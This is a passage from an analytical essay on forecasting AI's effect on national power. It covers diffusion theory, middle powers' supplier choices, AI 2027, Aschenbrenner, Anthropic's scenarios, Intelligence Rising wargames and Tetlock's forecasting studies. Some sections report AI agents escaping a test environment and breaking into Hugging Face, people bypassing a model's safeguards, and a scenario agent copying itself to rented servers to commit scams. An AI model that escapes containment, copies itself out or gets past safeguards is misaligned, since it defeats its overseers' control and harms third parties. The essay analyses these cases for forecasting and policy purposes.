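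Ding's claim is also narrower than the book's title suggests. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he was asking how, if technology was the driving force, it made Britain the economic leader. He was not offering a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power.

For AI, Ding favours the United States, because it has more people with the right skills and its companies have adopted digital technology faster. Experts whom RAND consulted in 2023 expected nearly the reverse. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) reports that they agreed China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance but might do better at building existing AI into its workflows, weapons and systems. So analysts can agree that diffusion matters and still expect different winners. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) supports the RAND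 experts on China's direction. Chip shortages have pushed Chinese companies towards cheap open-weight models that businesses can adapt, and Beijing has set its adoption targets to match. This shows that China is trying to spread AI, but it is not yet evidence of widespread adoption.

### Using the theory to forecast

Daniel Drezner doubts that diffusion theory can help with forecasting at all, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies are general-purpose. If green energy spreads more widely than AI, analysts will have measured the wrong skills. Ding answers that researchers can look for early signs that a technology is general-purpose. Sergio Petralia, for example, takes the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many classes of technology they cover.

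Drezner also objects that a general-purpose technology can take a generation to raise productivity. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity did not boom until the 1990s. Disappointing productivity figures in 2027 would therefore not refute a forecast based on diffusion, which makes the forecast hard to learn from.

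Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen warn of circular reasoning. If analysts call a training system effective only because the technology spread, no evidence could disprove the theory. Ding concedes that he does not specify which institutions work, and suggests decentralised systems may respond faster when the demand for skills changes. Wei and Solingen also note that governments can block a technology at home, as the Trump administration has tried to do with renewable energy.

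A simple sum shows what the theory implies. Suppose an AI technique raises adopters' productivity by 20%. The country that invented it stops at 30% adoption, measured as a share of the economy, and a country that started later reaches 60%:

- Inventor: 20% × 30% = 6%
- Later starter: 20% × 60% = 12%

The follower's economy grows by 12%, twice the inventor's 6%, but that may not change the balance of power. Ding puts China's GDP at around 65% of America's. If the inventor's economy starts at 100 and the follower's at 65, they end at 106 and 72.8, which leaves the follower at about 69% of the inventor's size. A power transition would take a much larger gain or several such technologies in a row.

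The calculation also assumes that everyone uses equally good AI and that followers pay nothing to foreign suppliers. If the inventor's companies had models that raised productivity by 40%, they would gain 12%, the same as the follower. If the follower paid a quarter of its gain to the companies that own the technology, it would keep 9%.

A country may not need to adopt AI widely to gain military power from it. A single agency with the best model for finding software flaws could break into a rival's networks even if hardly anyone else in the country used AI. This is no longer a remote possibility, since Rhodium Group describes Anthropic's Mythos as able to find and exploit unknown flaws at scale.

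The most important omission is AI research that speeds itself up. Suppose the gain to adopters doubles every year as the technique improves, and the inventor keeps the new versions to itself. At 30% adoption, the inventor's total gain goes from 6% to 12% to 24%, while the follower's stays at 12%. By the third year the inventor is well ahead, as the single-factor argument predicts.

The result changes if the follower can copy the inventor's technique. If the follower gets each version a year late, having twice the adoption exactly cancels the delay, and the two countries gain the same from the second year on. With a lag of seven months, the follower gains about a third more than the inventor. But if the technique's benefit doubled every three months, a seven-month lag would divide the follower's benefit by five, and twice the adoption would no longer make up for it. Which theory forecasts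 better therefore depends on how fast AI improves compared with how long it takes to copy.

### What middle powers choose

A country without a frontier laboratory could still gain a lot from AI, as long as it keeps access to the technology. It can buy access from American or Chinese companies, run open-weight models on its own computers, build a national system, or form a coalition with similar countries. Most countries will do several of these at once, so forecasting the mix is more useful than predicting which bloc a country will join.

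One way to predict whether a country will choose a closed American model or an open-weight one is to compare their price and quality, then account for the risk of being cut off from the closed model. In a hypothetical example, a ministry values the best closed model at 100 a year and an open-weight model at 80, after expenses. If a cut-off would cause a loss of 60 and has probability q, the closed model is worth 100 − 60q, so it is better when q is below one third. For a power grid, the loss from a sudden cut-off might be 400, and the open-weight model is then better when q is above 5%. A reasonable forecast is that countries will move their most sensitive work to open-weight models first and keep buying the best closed models for the rest.

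Governments had reason to raise their estimate of q in 2026. Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with heavy safeguards, and days later somebody found a way around them. An export control then shut the model off for all users. Rhodium Group reports a backlash from industry and from middle powers, who saw that they could lose access at any moment. It also describes customers using closed models for complex tasks, open-weight models for routine ones, and their own hardware for work involving commercial secrets. This pattern of use fits the calculation, but the evidence is mostly about companies.

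A government's choice between American and Chinese AI may matter less than it seems, because companies make many of these choices themselves. Adam Segal makes this point in *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a collection of forecasts from the Council on Foreign Relations (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues). He expects uptake abroad to depend partly on whether a model works with a country's systems for payment, identification and data privacy. A government could sign an agreement with Washington while its businesses download Chinese models.

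Forecasts that middle powers would build competitive systems of their own have done worse. In "The Plateau", a scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, one EU country's top AI company almost matches the American and Chinese leaders before the end of 2025. No European company came that close. Rhodium Group expects middle powers to struggle with self-sufficiency and considers China the only country with a credible path to it across the whole range of technologies, from raw materials to finished devices.

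The Centre's "Big AI" scenario is darker for Europe. By early 2027, Chinese companies are more than a year behind because they lack chips, and Washington is moving to restrict open-weight models. In one of the scenario's two endings, American companies threaten to leave the EU over regulation, and European businesses have no other supplier. The shut-off of Fable 5 showed that losing access was a realistic fear, although the cause was a safety flaw and not a dispute with the EU. But China was only about five to seven months behind in 2026, and anyone could run its open-weight models. Unless that changes, European customers would still be able to use Chinese models if American companies left.

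RAND has also published scenarios about much more powerful AI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures, three of which geopolitic.ro (2025) summarises. In "Cold War 2", many developers work on AGI, which strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States while others trail behind. In "The Corked Bottle", the world halts AGI development after a large-scale malfunction. A middle power would probably want several suppliers to bargain with in the first future, close ties with Washington in the second and a place in the system that monitors the halt in the third. The market for models in 2026 looked most like the first future, but this hardly tests the scenarios because all three depend on AGI.

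Whether a country will join a coalition is the hardest choice to predict because it depends on what the other members decide. Rhodium Group treats the G7, the EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel as a single "G7+" bloc. The United States needs these countries for chip manufacturing, power equipment and critical minerals, so they have more bargaining power than a ranking of AI models would suggest. But they disagree about how far to shut China out, and Rhodium Group also considers scenarios in which the bloc splits. A common network standard that excluded Chinese equipment would be good evidence that the coalition was forming.

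### Accidents and public backlash

Many forecasts of domestic politics begin with an accident. In the "Diplomacy" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000 from scams and thefts. Within weeks, AI safety tops diplomatic agendas. The American president asks companies to pause deployment, and Washington and Beijing later set up a hotline.

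Read as a forecast, the scenario put the accident more than a year too late. A real incident came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of what followed resembled the scenario. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and the United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September. But the scenario was wrong about the president, who did not call for a pause. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* reported nearly the opposite.

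It also dated the first call by a major AI company for a pause in development to February 2029. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. His proposals were milder than the company's demand in the scenario, a ban on all models above a certain capability, but they came more than two years earlier.

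The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" could not fulfil that prediction, because in the scenario the company itself makes the call. The Centre did expect conflict inside the companies, with safety teams urging caution while commercial departments pushed for releases. In "Big AI", by contrast, commercial aims win and the leading firms focus on keeping users and making money. Companies depend on researchers who are hard to replace, so a forecast that treats each laboratory as a single player leaves out the pressure those researchers can exert.

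Chris McGuire, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations collection around the start of 2026, predicted that AI would become a leading driver of American political debate. The Senate investigation described in Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* is consistent with this, but it shows only that politicians were paying attention. Scoring the forecast would require comparing AI with issues such as prices and immigration in polls or campaign spending.

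### Takeover, accord and regulation

In one of RAND's 2023 scenarios, fear of catastrophe leads the American government to take control of AI development, nationalising computing resources and data centres. In another, companies stay in charge and the government does not meaningfully regulate them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, was much closer to the second. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

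Pavel and colleagues did not predict such an accord, although they recommended that governments offer companies economic incentives in return for influence. Their takeover scenario was wrong about ownership but less wrong about control, since an export control was enough to switch off Fable 5 everywhere. Michael Horowitz, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, forecast that large binding international agreements were unlikely in 2026. He was right through the end of September, when the American and Chinese governments had only a new dialogue and the companies had only a voluntary accord.

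One forecast that looked safe proved wrong because of the EU's delay. Kat Duffy, in the same collection, wrote that the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would take full effect in August 2026. She warned that implementing the rules would be very difficult but did not forecast a postponement. On 27 July, an amending law that moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others came into force, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, so there was public evidence against the original date.

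RAND's broader forecast, that governments would keep falling behind the technology, was more accurate. The same law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026, so a forecast that Europe would simply deregulate would have been wrong.

American states moved towards more regulation. Duffy had predicted that a patchwork of state rules would start to have a real effect in 2026, and named laws in Illinois, Colorado and California. New York's RAISE Act, which she did not name, fits the forecast. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers of frontier models to register from November 2026, according to WXXI News and Mondaq. McGuire expected regulating AI in the United States to become harder if Chinese companies caught up with American ones. Chinese companies stayed roughly as far behind as before, so New York's law does not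 contradict his forecast.

RAND's picture of companies without meaningful regulation therefore fits federal policy better than New York State's. Anyone forecasting "American AI regulation" needs to specify the level of government and whether a promise that no court can enforce would count.

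## Detailed scenarios and wargames

RAND and the Centre for Future Generations describe several futures in outline. *AI 2027* follows one storyline month by month, down to how many chips China owns and which nuclear plant powers its main data centre. Readers can check each detail of such a story, but the more details it has, the less likely it is that all of them will come true.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

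AI 2027 was written by starting from the present day and repeatedly asking what would happen next. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the one after it, and so on to an ending. Then they scrapped the story and started again, many times. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. The first version they finished ended in an all-out race, and they later added a more hopeful branch that starts from roughly the same premises.

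Many of the numbers in *AI 2027* come from extending trends. For example, China's stock of AI chips doubles in the scenario between early 2026 and early 2027, in line with the trend in global chip production. There was no such trend to extend for the decisions of a president or a general secretary. The scenario drew instead on expert interviews and, according to a teaching walkthrough, about 25 tabletop exercises (small wargames) and feedback from more than 100 people. The political half therefore rests on weaker evidence than the technical half. Much of the political half is also set later, and *AI 2027* describes its forecasts as substantially more uncertain after 2026.

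### What the story predicts about governments

In the AI 2027 scenario, Beijing creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant in mid-2026, with a huge data centre and secure housing for researchers, and sends it more than 80% of China's new AI chips. Chinese intelligence agencies think they can steal a model from OpenBrain, a fictional US company, but perhaps only once, so the leadership must decide whether to wait for a better one. In February 2027 they steal the weights, or parameters, of Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research.

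The American president has just decided against nationalising OpenBrain, because his advisers warned that it would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". After the theft, he adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage, because China has cut its main data centre off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. China proposes an arms control treaty, without success.

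Several of the claims were due by December 2026:

| Date in the story | Claim | Evidence by December 2026 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | The best Chinese company is about six months behind | Epoch's scores imply a lag of five to seven months during the year | Close |
| Mid-2026 | China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | ChinaTalk estimates one eighth | Close, but nobody knows the true figure |
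| Year to mid-2026 | Huawei makes 2 million 910C chips | Reported output and plans imply about 450,000 | Far too high |
| Mid-2026 | Beijing starts to nationalise AI research | DeepSeek sold stakes to 31 investors in its second funding round, without votes | No public sign of it |
| Mid-2026 | Almost half of China's AI compute works for one group | The leading companies still release competing models | Probably wrong |
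| Late 2026 | The Pentagon quietly starts to contract directly with the leading company | By June, the Pentagon was in open dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models | Roughly right, but earlier and louder |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2, and America retaliates | | Not yet due |

The story was accurate about the size of the gap but much less accurate about Beijing's response. In the story, Beijing gathers the country's chips in one secure zone. Alibaba and ByteDance were doing almost the opposite, training their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). A secret scheme for sharing research could still exist, and merging the laboratories takes Beijing a year in the story, so a full merger would not be overdue until mid-2027.

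The result also depends on which version of the scenario a reader checks. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on one co-author's blog, Astral Codex Ten, summarizes the scenario and has China "waking up" in early 2027, about the same time as the American government. By that version, no prediction about Beijing has failed yet. The AI Futures Project's summary on the scenario's website gives the Centralized Development Zone 10% of the world's AI compute. The full text gives all of China about 12% in mid-2026, and the whole DeepCent group almost half of that, or about 6% of the world's total.

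Even after February, it will be hard to tell whether the predicted theft happened, since neither government would have to announce it. In the scenario, China catches up through espionage and pooled chips. Chinese companies have since shown that distillation can close part of the gap at much lower risk. This weakens the motive for theft but doesn't remove it, because a distilled model is usually weaker than the original.

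### What the authors' own grading tested

In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the team's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated the pace of progress on each quantitative measure, where 1 means that progress was as fast as predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, progress on these measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

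This figure depends on how the team averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, so it averaged within each category first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The individual results also varied a lot:

- The team expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
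- The length of coding task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the team's model, or 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error.

AI 2027 also placed OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. Its authors now put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months. The error matters politically because the scenario gives Washington one obvious company to build a national project around. One of the White House's contingency plans in the scenario is to give the trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain, raising its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. If several companies were level, the president would have to choose one, the others would have much stronger grounds to resist, and spies would have more companies to target.

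None of this tested the China storyline, which begins in mid-2026. The 65% figure measures speed, not the share of predictions that came true. The AI Futures Project recommends checking whether events are roughly on track, then stretching or shrinking the timeline to fit. It used this method, and allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, to move the period between fully automated coding and superintelligence from 2027 to somewhere between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

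If politics slowed by the same factor, Beijing would start to nationalise its laboratories around spring 2027, and the theft would happen around early 2028. But it might not, since leaders also respond to elections, wars and the personalities around them. Another danger is that a scenario can never be proved wrong if its dates keep moving. The authors could address this by naming a date after which they would count the nationalisation forecast as wrong.

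### A Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the American government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, progress convinces scientists, executives and officials that AGI is close, and a frightening demonstration follows. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington becomes sombre. Congress provides trillions of dollars, the leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

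The argument relies mainly on two analogies. In early March 2020 few American leaders took COVID-19 seriously, and within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Physicists warned President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb in 1939, but Enrico Fermi at first got just $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. In both cases the government did little at first, then acted on a large scale. The analogies are reasonable, but they also mean that inaction in 2026 hardly counts against the forecast. They leave out cases where no such effort followed an alarm, and a forecaster would need those to estimate a base rate.

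Aschenbrenner predicted a frightening demonstration of AI, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself. One came more or less on time in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The response was much smaller than he predicted. The US government agreed to a dialogue with China and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies, which kept control of their own models and continued to compete. His forecast runs until 2028, so it is still unresolved.

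The forecast also needs a clearer threshold. Aschenbrenner says the project need not involve literal nationalisation and could resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that scores his predictions, calls his proposal the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* saw a step towards the project in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture. As a share of GDP, Stargate's yearly investment was roughly comparable to the Manhattan Project's peak cost. But private companies run Stargate, and if size alone counted, almost any large data centre would confirm the forecast. A fair test might be whether the government directs the joint research of at least two leading laboratories and decides when they can deploy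 the results.

Aschenbrenner's most specific claim about China, quoted in Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), was that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That window closed in June 2026. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can judge the claim with confidence, because a successful theft may stay secret and "key AGI breakthroughs" is vague. American advances did reach China quickly. DeepSeek reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about four months, and other Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale. But these known routes differ from the infiltration he warned about, and better security at the laboratories would do little to close them.

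He was more accurate in *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter, where he wrote that China could still compete. *AGI as National Security*, a set of notes on the essays, lists his reasons: China could make usable chips that gave a third to half as much performance for the money as Nvidia's, build power plants very quickly, and steal algorithms. China did stay in the race, although chips have held it back more than this list suggests. He also thought that China would probably have launched a "formidable" AGI effort by the time the US government reacted. Rendall and colleagues saw no sign of a Chinese race to superintelligence in 2026.

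### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic published a pair of scenarios in May 2026 to argue for a policy. In the first, Washington tightens export controls and disrupts distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's by 2028. The United States uses its lead to attract allies and to bargain with Beijing over AI safety. In the second, Washington does not act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI around the world through their data centres.

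In its introduction to the paper, Anthropic says that China catches up with and even overtakes America in the second future. In the scenario, however, Chinese models are still slightly behind, by about as much as in 2026. Since the capability gap barely changes, the harm in this bad future comes from how widely China uses its models and what its military does with them.

The scenarios pair each policy with only one outcome. But China could keep up even if Washington tightened its controls, perhaps because Chinese chips improve. The United States could also loosen them and still pull ahead, because American laboratories use AI to speed up their research. A reader who sees only two of the four combinations may conclude that the policy decides the result, which is the point in dispute.

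Anthropic supports its case with an estimate that if America strengthened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. The rough formula that reproduces the Institute for Progress's figures gives a lead of about 11 months for an 11-fold advantage without any distillation, which is just below the bottom of Anthropic's range.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and it asks the government to promote American AI abroad, which would help its sales. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because it wants to sell more chips to China. Anthropic's interest doesn't make its scenarios wrong, but the company chose which futures to describe, so a government should at least ask someone without a stake to write the two missing ones.

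### What detail costs

Eight steps from *AI 2027* show how much probability a detailed story can lose:

1. China begins to pool its laboratories.
2. An American company builds an AI that triples its research speed.
3. The company keeps the model internal.
4. China steals it.
5. The company notices.
6. The president leaves the company in private hands.
7. He orders cyberattacks.
8. The attacks fail.

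If each step had an 80% chance and none affected the others, the chance of all eight would be 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

In practice the steps affect each other. China can't steal a model that nobody has built, and the president is much more likely to order cyberattacks after a theft than without one. So, as in the forecast that China will nationalise its leading laboratory, each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier ones. If the first step has an 80% chance and each later one has a 95% chance given the steps before it, the whole scenario has a 56% chance. An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. If China pooled its laboratories successfully, it might feel less need to steal.

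Steps can also share a cause. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each step has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the whole story now has a 35% chance, about twice the figure for independent steps. If a forecaster knows only that each step has an 80% chance, the story's probability could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Writers who want readers to treat a long scenario as a forecast should therefore explain which steps share a cause.

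People are bad at making this correction. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested professional forecasters at a conference, as they reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended, both in 1983. The average estimates were about 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the two events together. The two together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because every future that contains both events contains the suspension.

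Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves. The invasion probably made a diplomatic break easier to imagine, and the people who saw only the shorter question may not have thought of an invasion. A forecaster who finds a detailed story convincing should reconsider the probability of the simple event it contains. For example, the chance that China steals some American model by some route must be at least as high as the chance of the specific theft in *AI 2027*.

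Some of the details in these scenarios were never likely to come true. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that the Pentagon uses a particular type of contract with OpenBrain, then adds that its authors are not at all confident in this and chose something specific "for the sake of concreteness". This is good practice when writing a scenario, but it misleads readers who treat every detail as a prediction.

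The authors don't claim that the whole story will happen. They defend it as one path, the one they considered most likely when they wrote it, and argue that writing a path out exposes its assumptions. The point about likelihood is sound. In the example with eight independent steps, the full story has a 17% chance, while each story in which only one named step fails has about 4%, so the full story is by far the most likely single path. But the eight stories with exactly one failed step have a combined chance of 34%. In this example, a government that plans only for the full story is therefore about twice as likely to face one in which a single step fails.

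The same team also defends scenarios as a test of policy. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. The writer has to describe how a rival reacts, which an abstract proposal can leave out. Anthropic's first scenario would benefit from this test, because it calls America's large lead a powerful deterrent to aggression but doesn't describe the moment when Beijing learns that it is 18 months behind.

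A scenario written by one team will still contain that team's blind spots. In Jasmine Sun's interview *daniel kokotaljo*, *AI 2027*'s lead author says he hopes many other people will write scenarios too. The Centre for Future Generations built several, with structured feedback from outside experts. It also took informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*, so agreement between its scenarios and *AI 2027* is not fully independent evidence.

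### One round of Intelligence Rising

In a wargame, another person chooses the rival's moves, so a single writer no longer controls both sides. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise, smaller than military wargames that can last a week and take a year to prepare. Its designers use it mainly for teaching, and one stated purpose is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

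Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each team usually has two or three players. One round covers two years and might go like this, with moves that the facilitators report from real games:

1. The teams negotiate. The American government offers Microsoft favourable regulation if it will develop autonomous weapons.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of. It also divides its researchers between projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which advances have to come before others. China decides to hack an American company, and keeps this secret.
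3. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done.
4. The facilitator works out the results together. Each team has a budget and scores for soft power, military power and cyber power, and dice settle many of the contests. China's hack succeeds, and Tencent gains research that it didn't do itself.
5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including harms from the new technology, and adjusts a score for global stability. After every second round, a dice roll weighted by recent events decides the American presidential election.

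The game progresses towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team that builds it rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe.

### What the facilitators found

Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Players used cyber operations to spy early in the game, and later these operations often decided the result. Companies usually sided with their own government, and the players representing China and its technology company often spent most of the game at the same table. Full nationalisation happened more easily in China, while the American government tended to form partnerships with companies.

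Several teams often reached the final technology in the same round. This is dangerous because one unsafe system is enough to end the game badly. If three systems each had an independent 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure), all three would be safe only 34% of the time.

In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In around a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan mainly to take its chip factories, and the invasion slowed AI development without stopping it. Agreements to slow down were rare. When teams made one, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity cheated. Teams that did well had generally started building trust years before the end.

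The facilitators say that no team delayed deploying its final system because of imminent safety concerns, although almost every game included that option. Real companies have shown at least a little more caution. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, though it had much less to lose by pausing than a team about to win the game.

Running the games made the facilitators more worried about a war over AI. It also made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, partly because players who represented China tended to take safety seriously. In the games, a large lead by either side was dangerous without a promise to the loser, whereas Anthropic's scenarios assume that a large American lead is the safest outcome.

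### Why repeated behaviour is weak evidence

Some of the patterns in the 43 games come from the rules, so the fact that the loser attacks in many of them doesn't show that a real government would do the same. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and then found that governments were usually slow. An American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, for instance for opposition in Congress, which probably helps explain why nationalisation is rarer in America. The designers also made technology advance faster than they expected it to in reality. The last-minute attacks may partly reflect the format too, because players who know that the game is about to end don't have to play through the consequences.

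The players were also a narrow group. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the UK, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were fully online. Five were at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. Knowing the subject made their moves more realistic in some ways, but it didn't mean they knew how the Politburo makes decisions. The facilitators noticed that players, mostly Americans and Europeans, were more comfortable in Western roles. Even American players struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The finding that China behaves more responsibly than America therefore mostly reflects how Westerners imagine China.

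The same three people designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they list this as a limitation. They also shared lessons between games and filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43. Such links between games reduce the information in a sample. Under a standard formula, n games with an average correlation of r are equivalent to about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent games. If the correlation is 0.2, which is only a guess, the 43 games are equivalent to fewer than five. More games of the same kind would add very little, and no number of them would correct a bias they all share.

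The typical game resembles *AI 2027*, with theft, two national blocs and failed talks near the end. They may agree because they started from similar ideas about what governments want, rather than because two independent methods reached the same result. Both works cite Aschenbrenner's essays and the same RAND report on the security of model weights, and the *AI 2027* team used wargames of its own.

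The game's choice of companies reflected a shared and misleading assumption that large firms would lead AI development. Players could run firms such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent, but the designers later acknowledged that startups had produced many of the best models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu became leaders in China, and none of them was a team in the game. Kai-Fu Lee had made a similar mistake in 2018.

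Wargames are more useful for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. If a player finds a way to cheat on a treaty, the treaty has that weakness whether or not the player resembles a general. To learn how likely an outcome is, designers would have to change one element at a time, for example by hiding which round is last or removing the extra checks on American nationalisation, and see which patterns persist. The facilitators want other teams to develop their own games and compare results. A few games in which Chinese officials or scholars played China would probably be more informative than another 43 games with the usual players.

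## Probability forecasts and their track record

Researchers can also test forecasting without wargames, by asking people for the probabilities of future events and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known. Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist, has run such tests since the mid-1980s. Most of his questions were about elections, wars, borders and economies rather than AI, but the results are probably the best evidence on how far ahead anyone can predict what governments will do.

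### Experts and the dart-throwing chimp

For his first big study, the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011, *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*). A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Most forecasts looked one to five years ahead. Tetlock compared the experts with an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts at the answers, which amounts to giving each of three answers a one-third chance.

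In Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the average expert did slightly better than random guessing (the "dart-throwing chimp") and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Many people retold this as experts being no better than chimps. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalls that the British politician Michael Gove used the book during the Brexit debate as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving the European Union.

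The comparison with the chimp hides how much the experts knew. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by a grant-making foundation, reprints the book's detailed scores. They convert to roughly these figures:

| Forecasts | Average gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
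| Experts, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

The experts could tell likely events from unlikely ones to some extent, since they predicted some of the variation and a forecaster who gave every event the same probability would have predicted none. But they lost much of the benefit through overconfidence. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. Such forecasts average a Brier score of 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. If the experts had said 70% instead, their average would have improved to 0.21.

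The average also combines two kinds of experts, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs explained most things with one big idea and often called events certain or impossible. They did much worse than random guessing. Foxes used many kinds of evidence and were less sure of themselves. They did better than random guessing, and sometimes better than the rule of predicting more of the same, though not by much. Kai-Fu Lee's 2018 forecast was the hedgehog kind because it relied so heavily on China's data.

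The table's finding about specialists is harder to dismiss. People forecasting outside their own field did about as well as the experts in it. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) accepted that the experts had barely beaten chance but objected that Tetlock's sample of questions was severely selected. A study that leaves out questions every specialist finds easy will understate what specialists know.

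The book contains very few results beyond five years, so it can't settle whether anyone can see further ahead than that, though people also cite it as evidence that nobody can. Tetlock himself has written that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but the decline in the table is small, and the non-experts' calibration improved slightly.

### How the Good Judgment Project improved forecasts

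In 2011, the research agency of the American intelligence services, IARPA, started a tournament in which five teams competed to predict world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by a wide margin every year. Its method worked like this:

1. The project assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in teams. It also gave a random group an hour of training on base rates, common biases and how to extend trends.
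2. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in elite teams.
3. It combined everyone's forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records.
4. It then moved the combined forecast closer to 0% or 100%.

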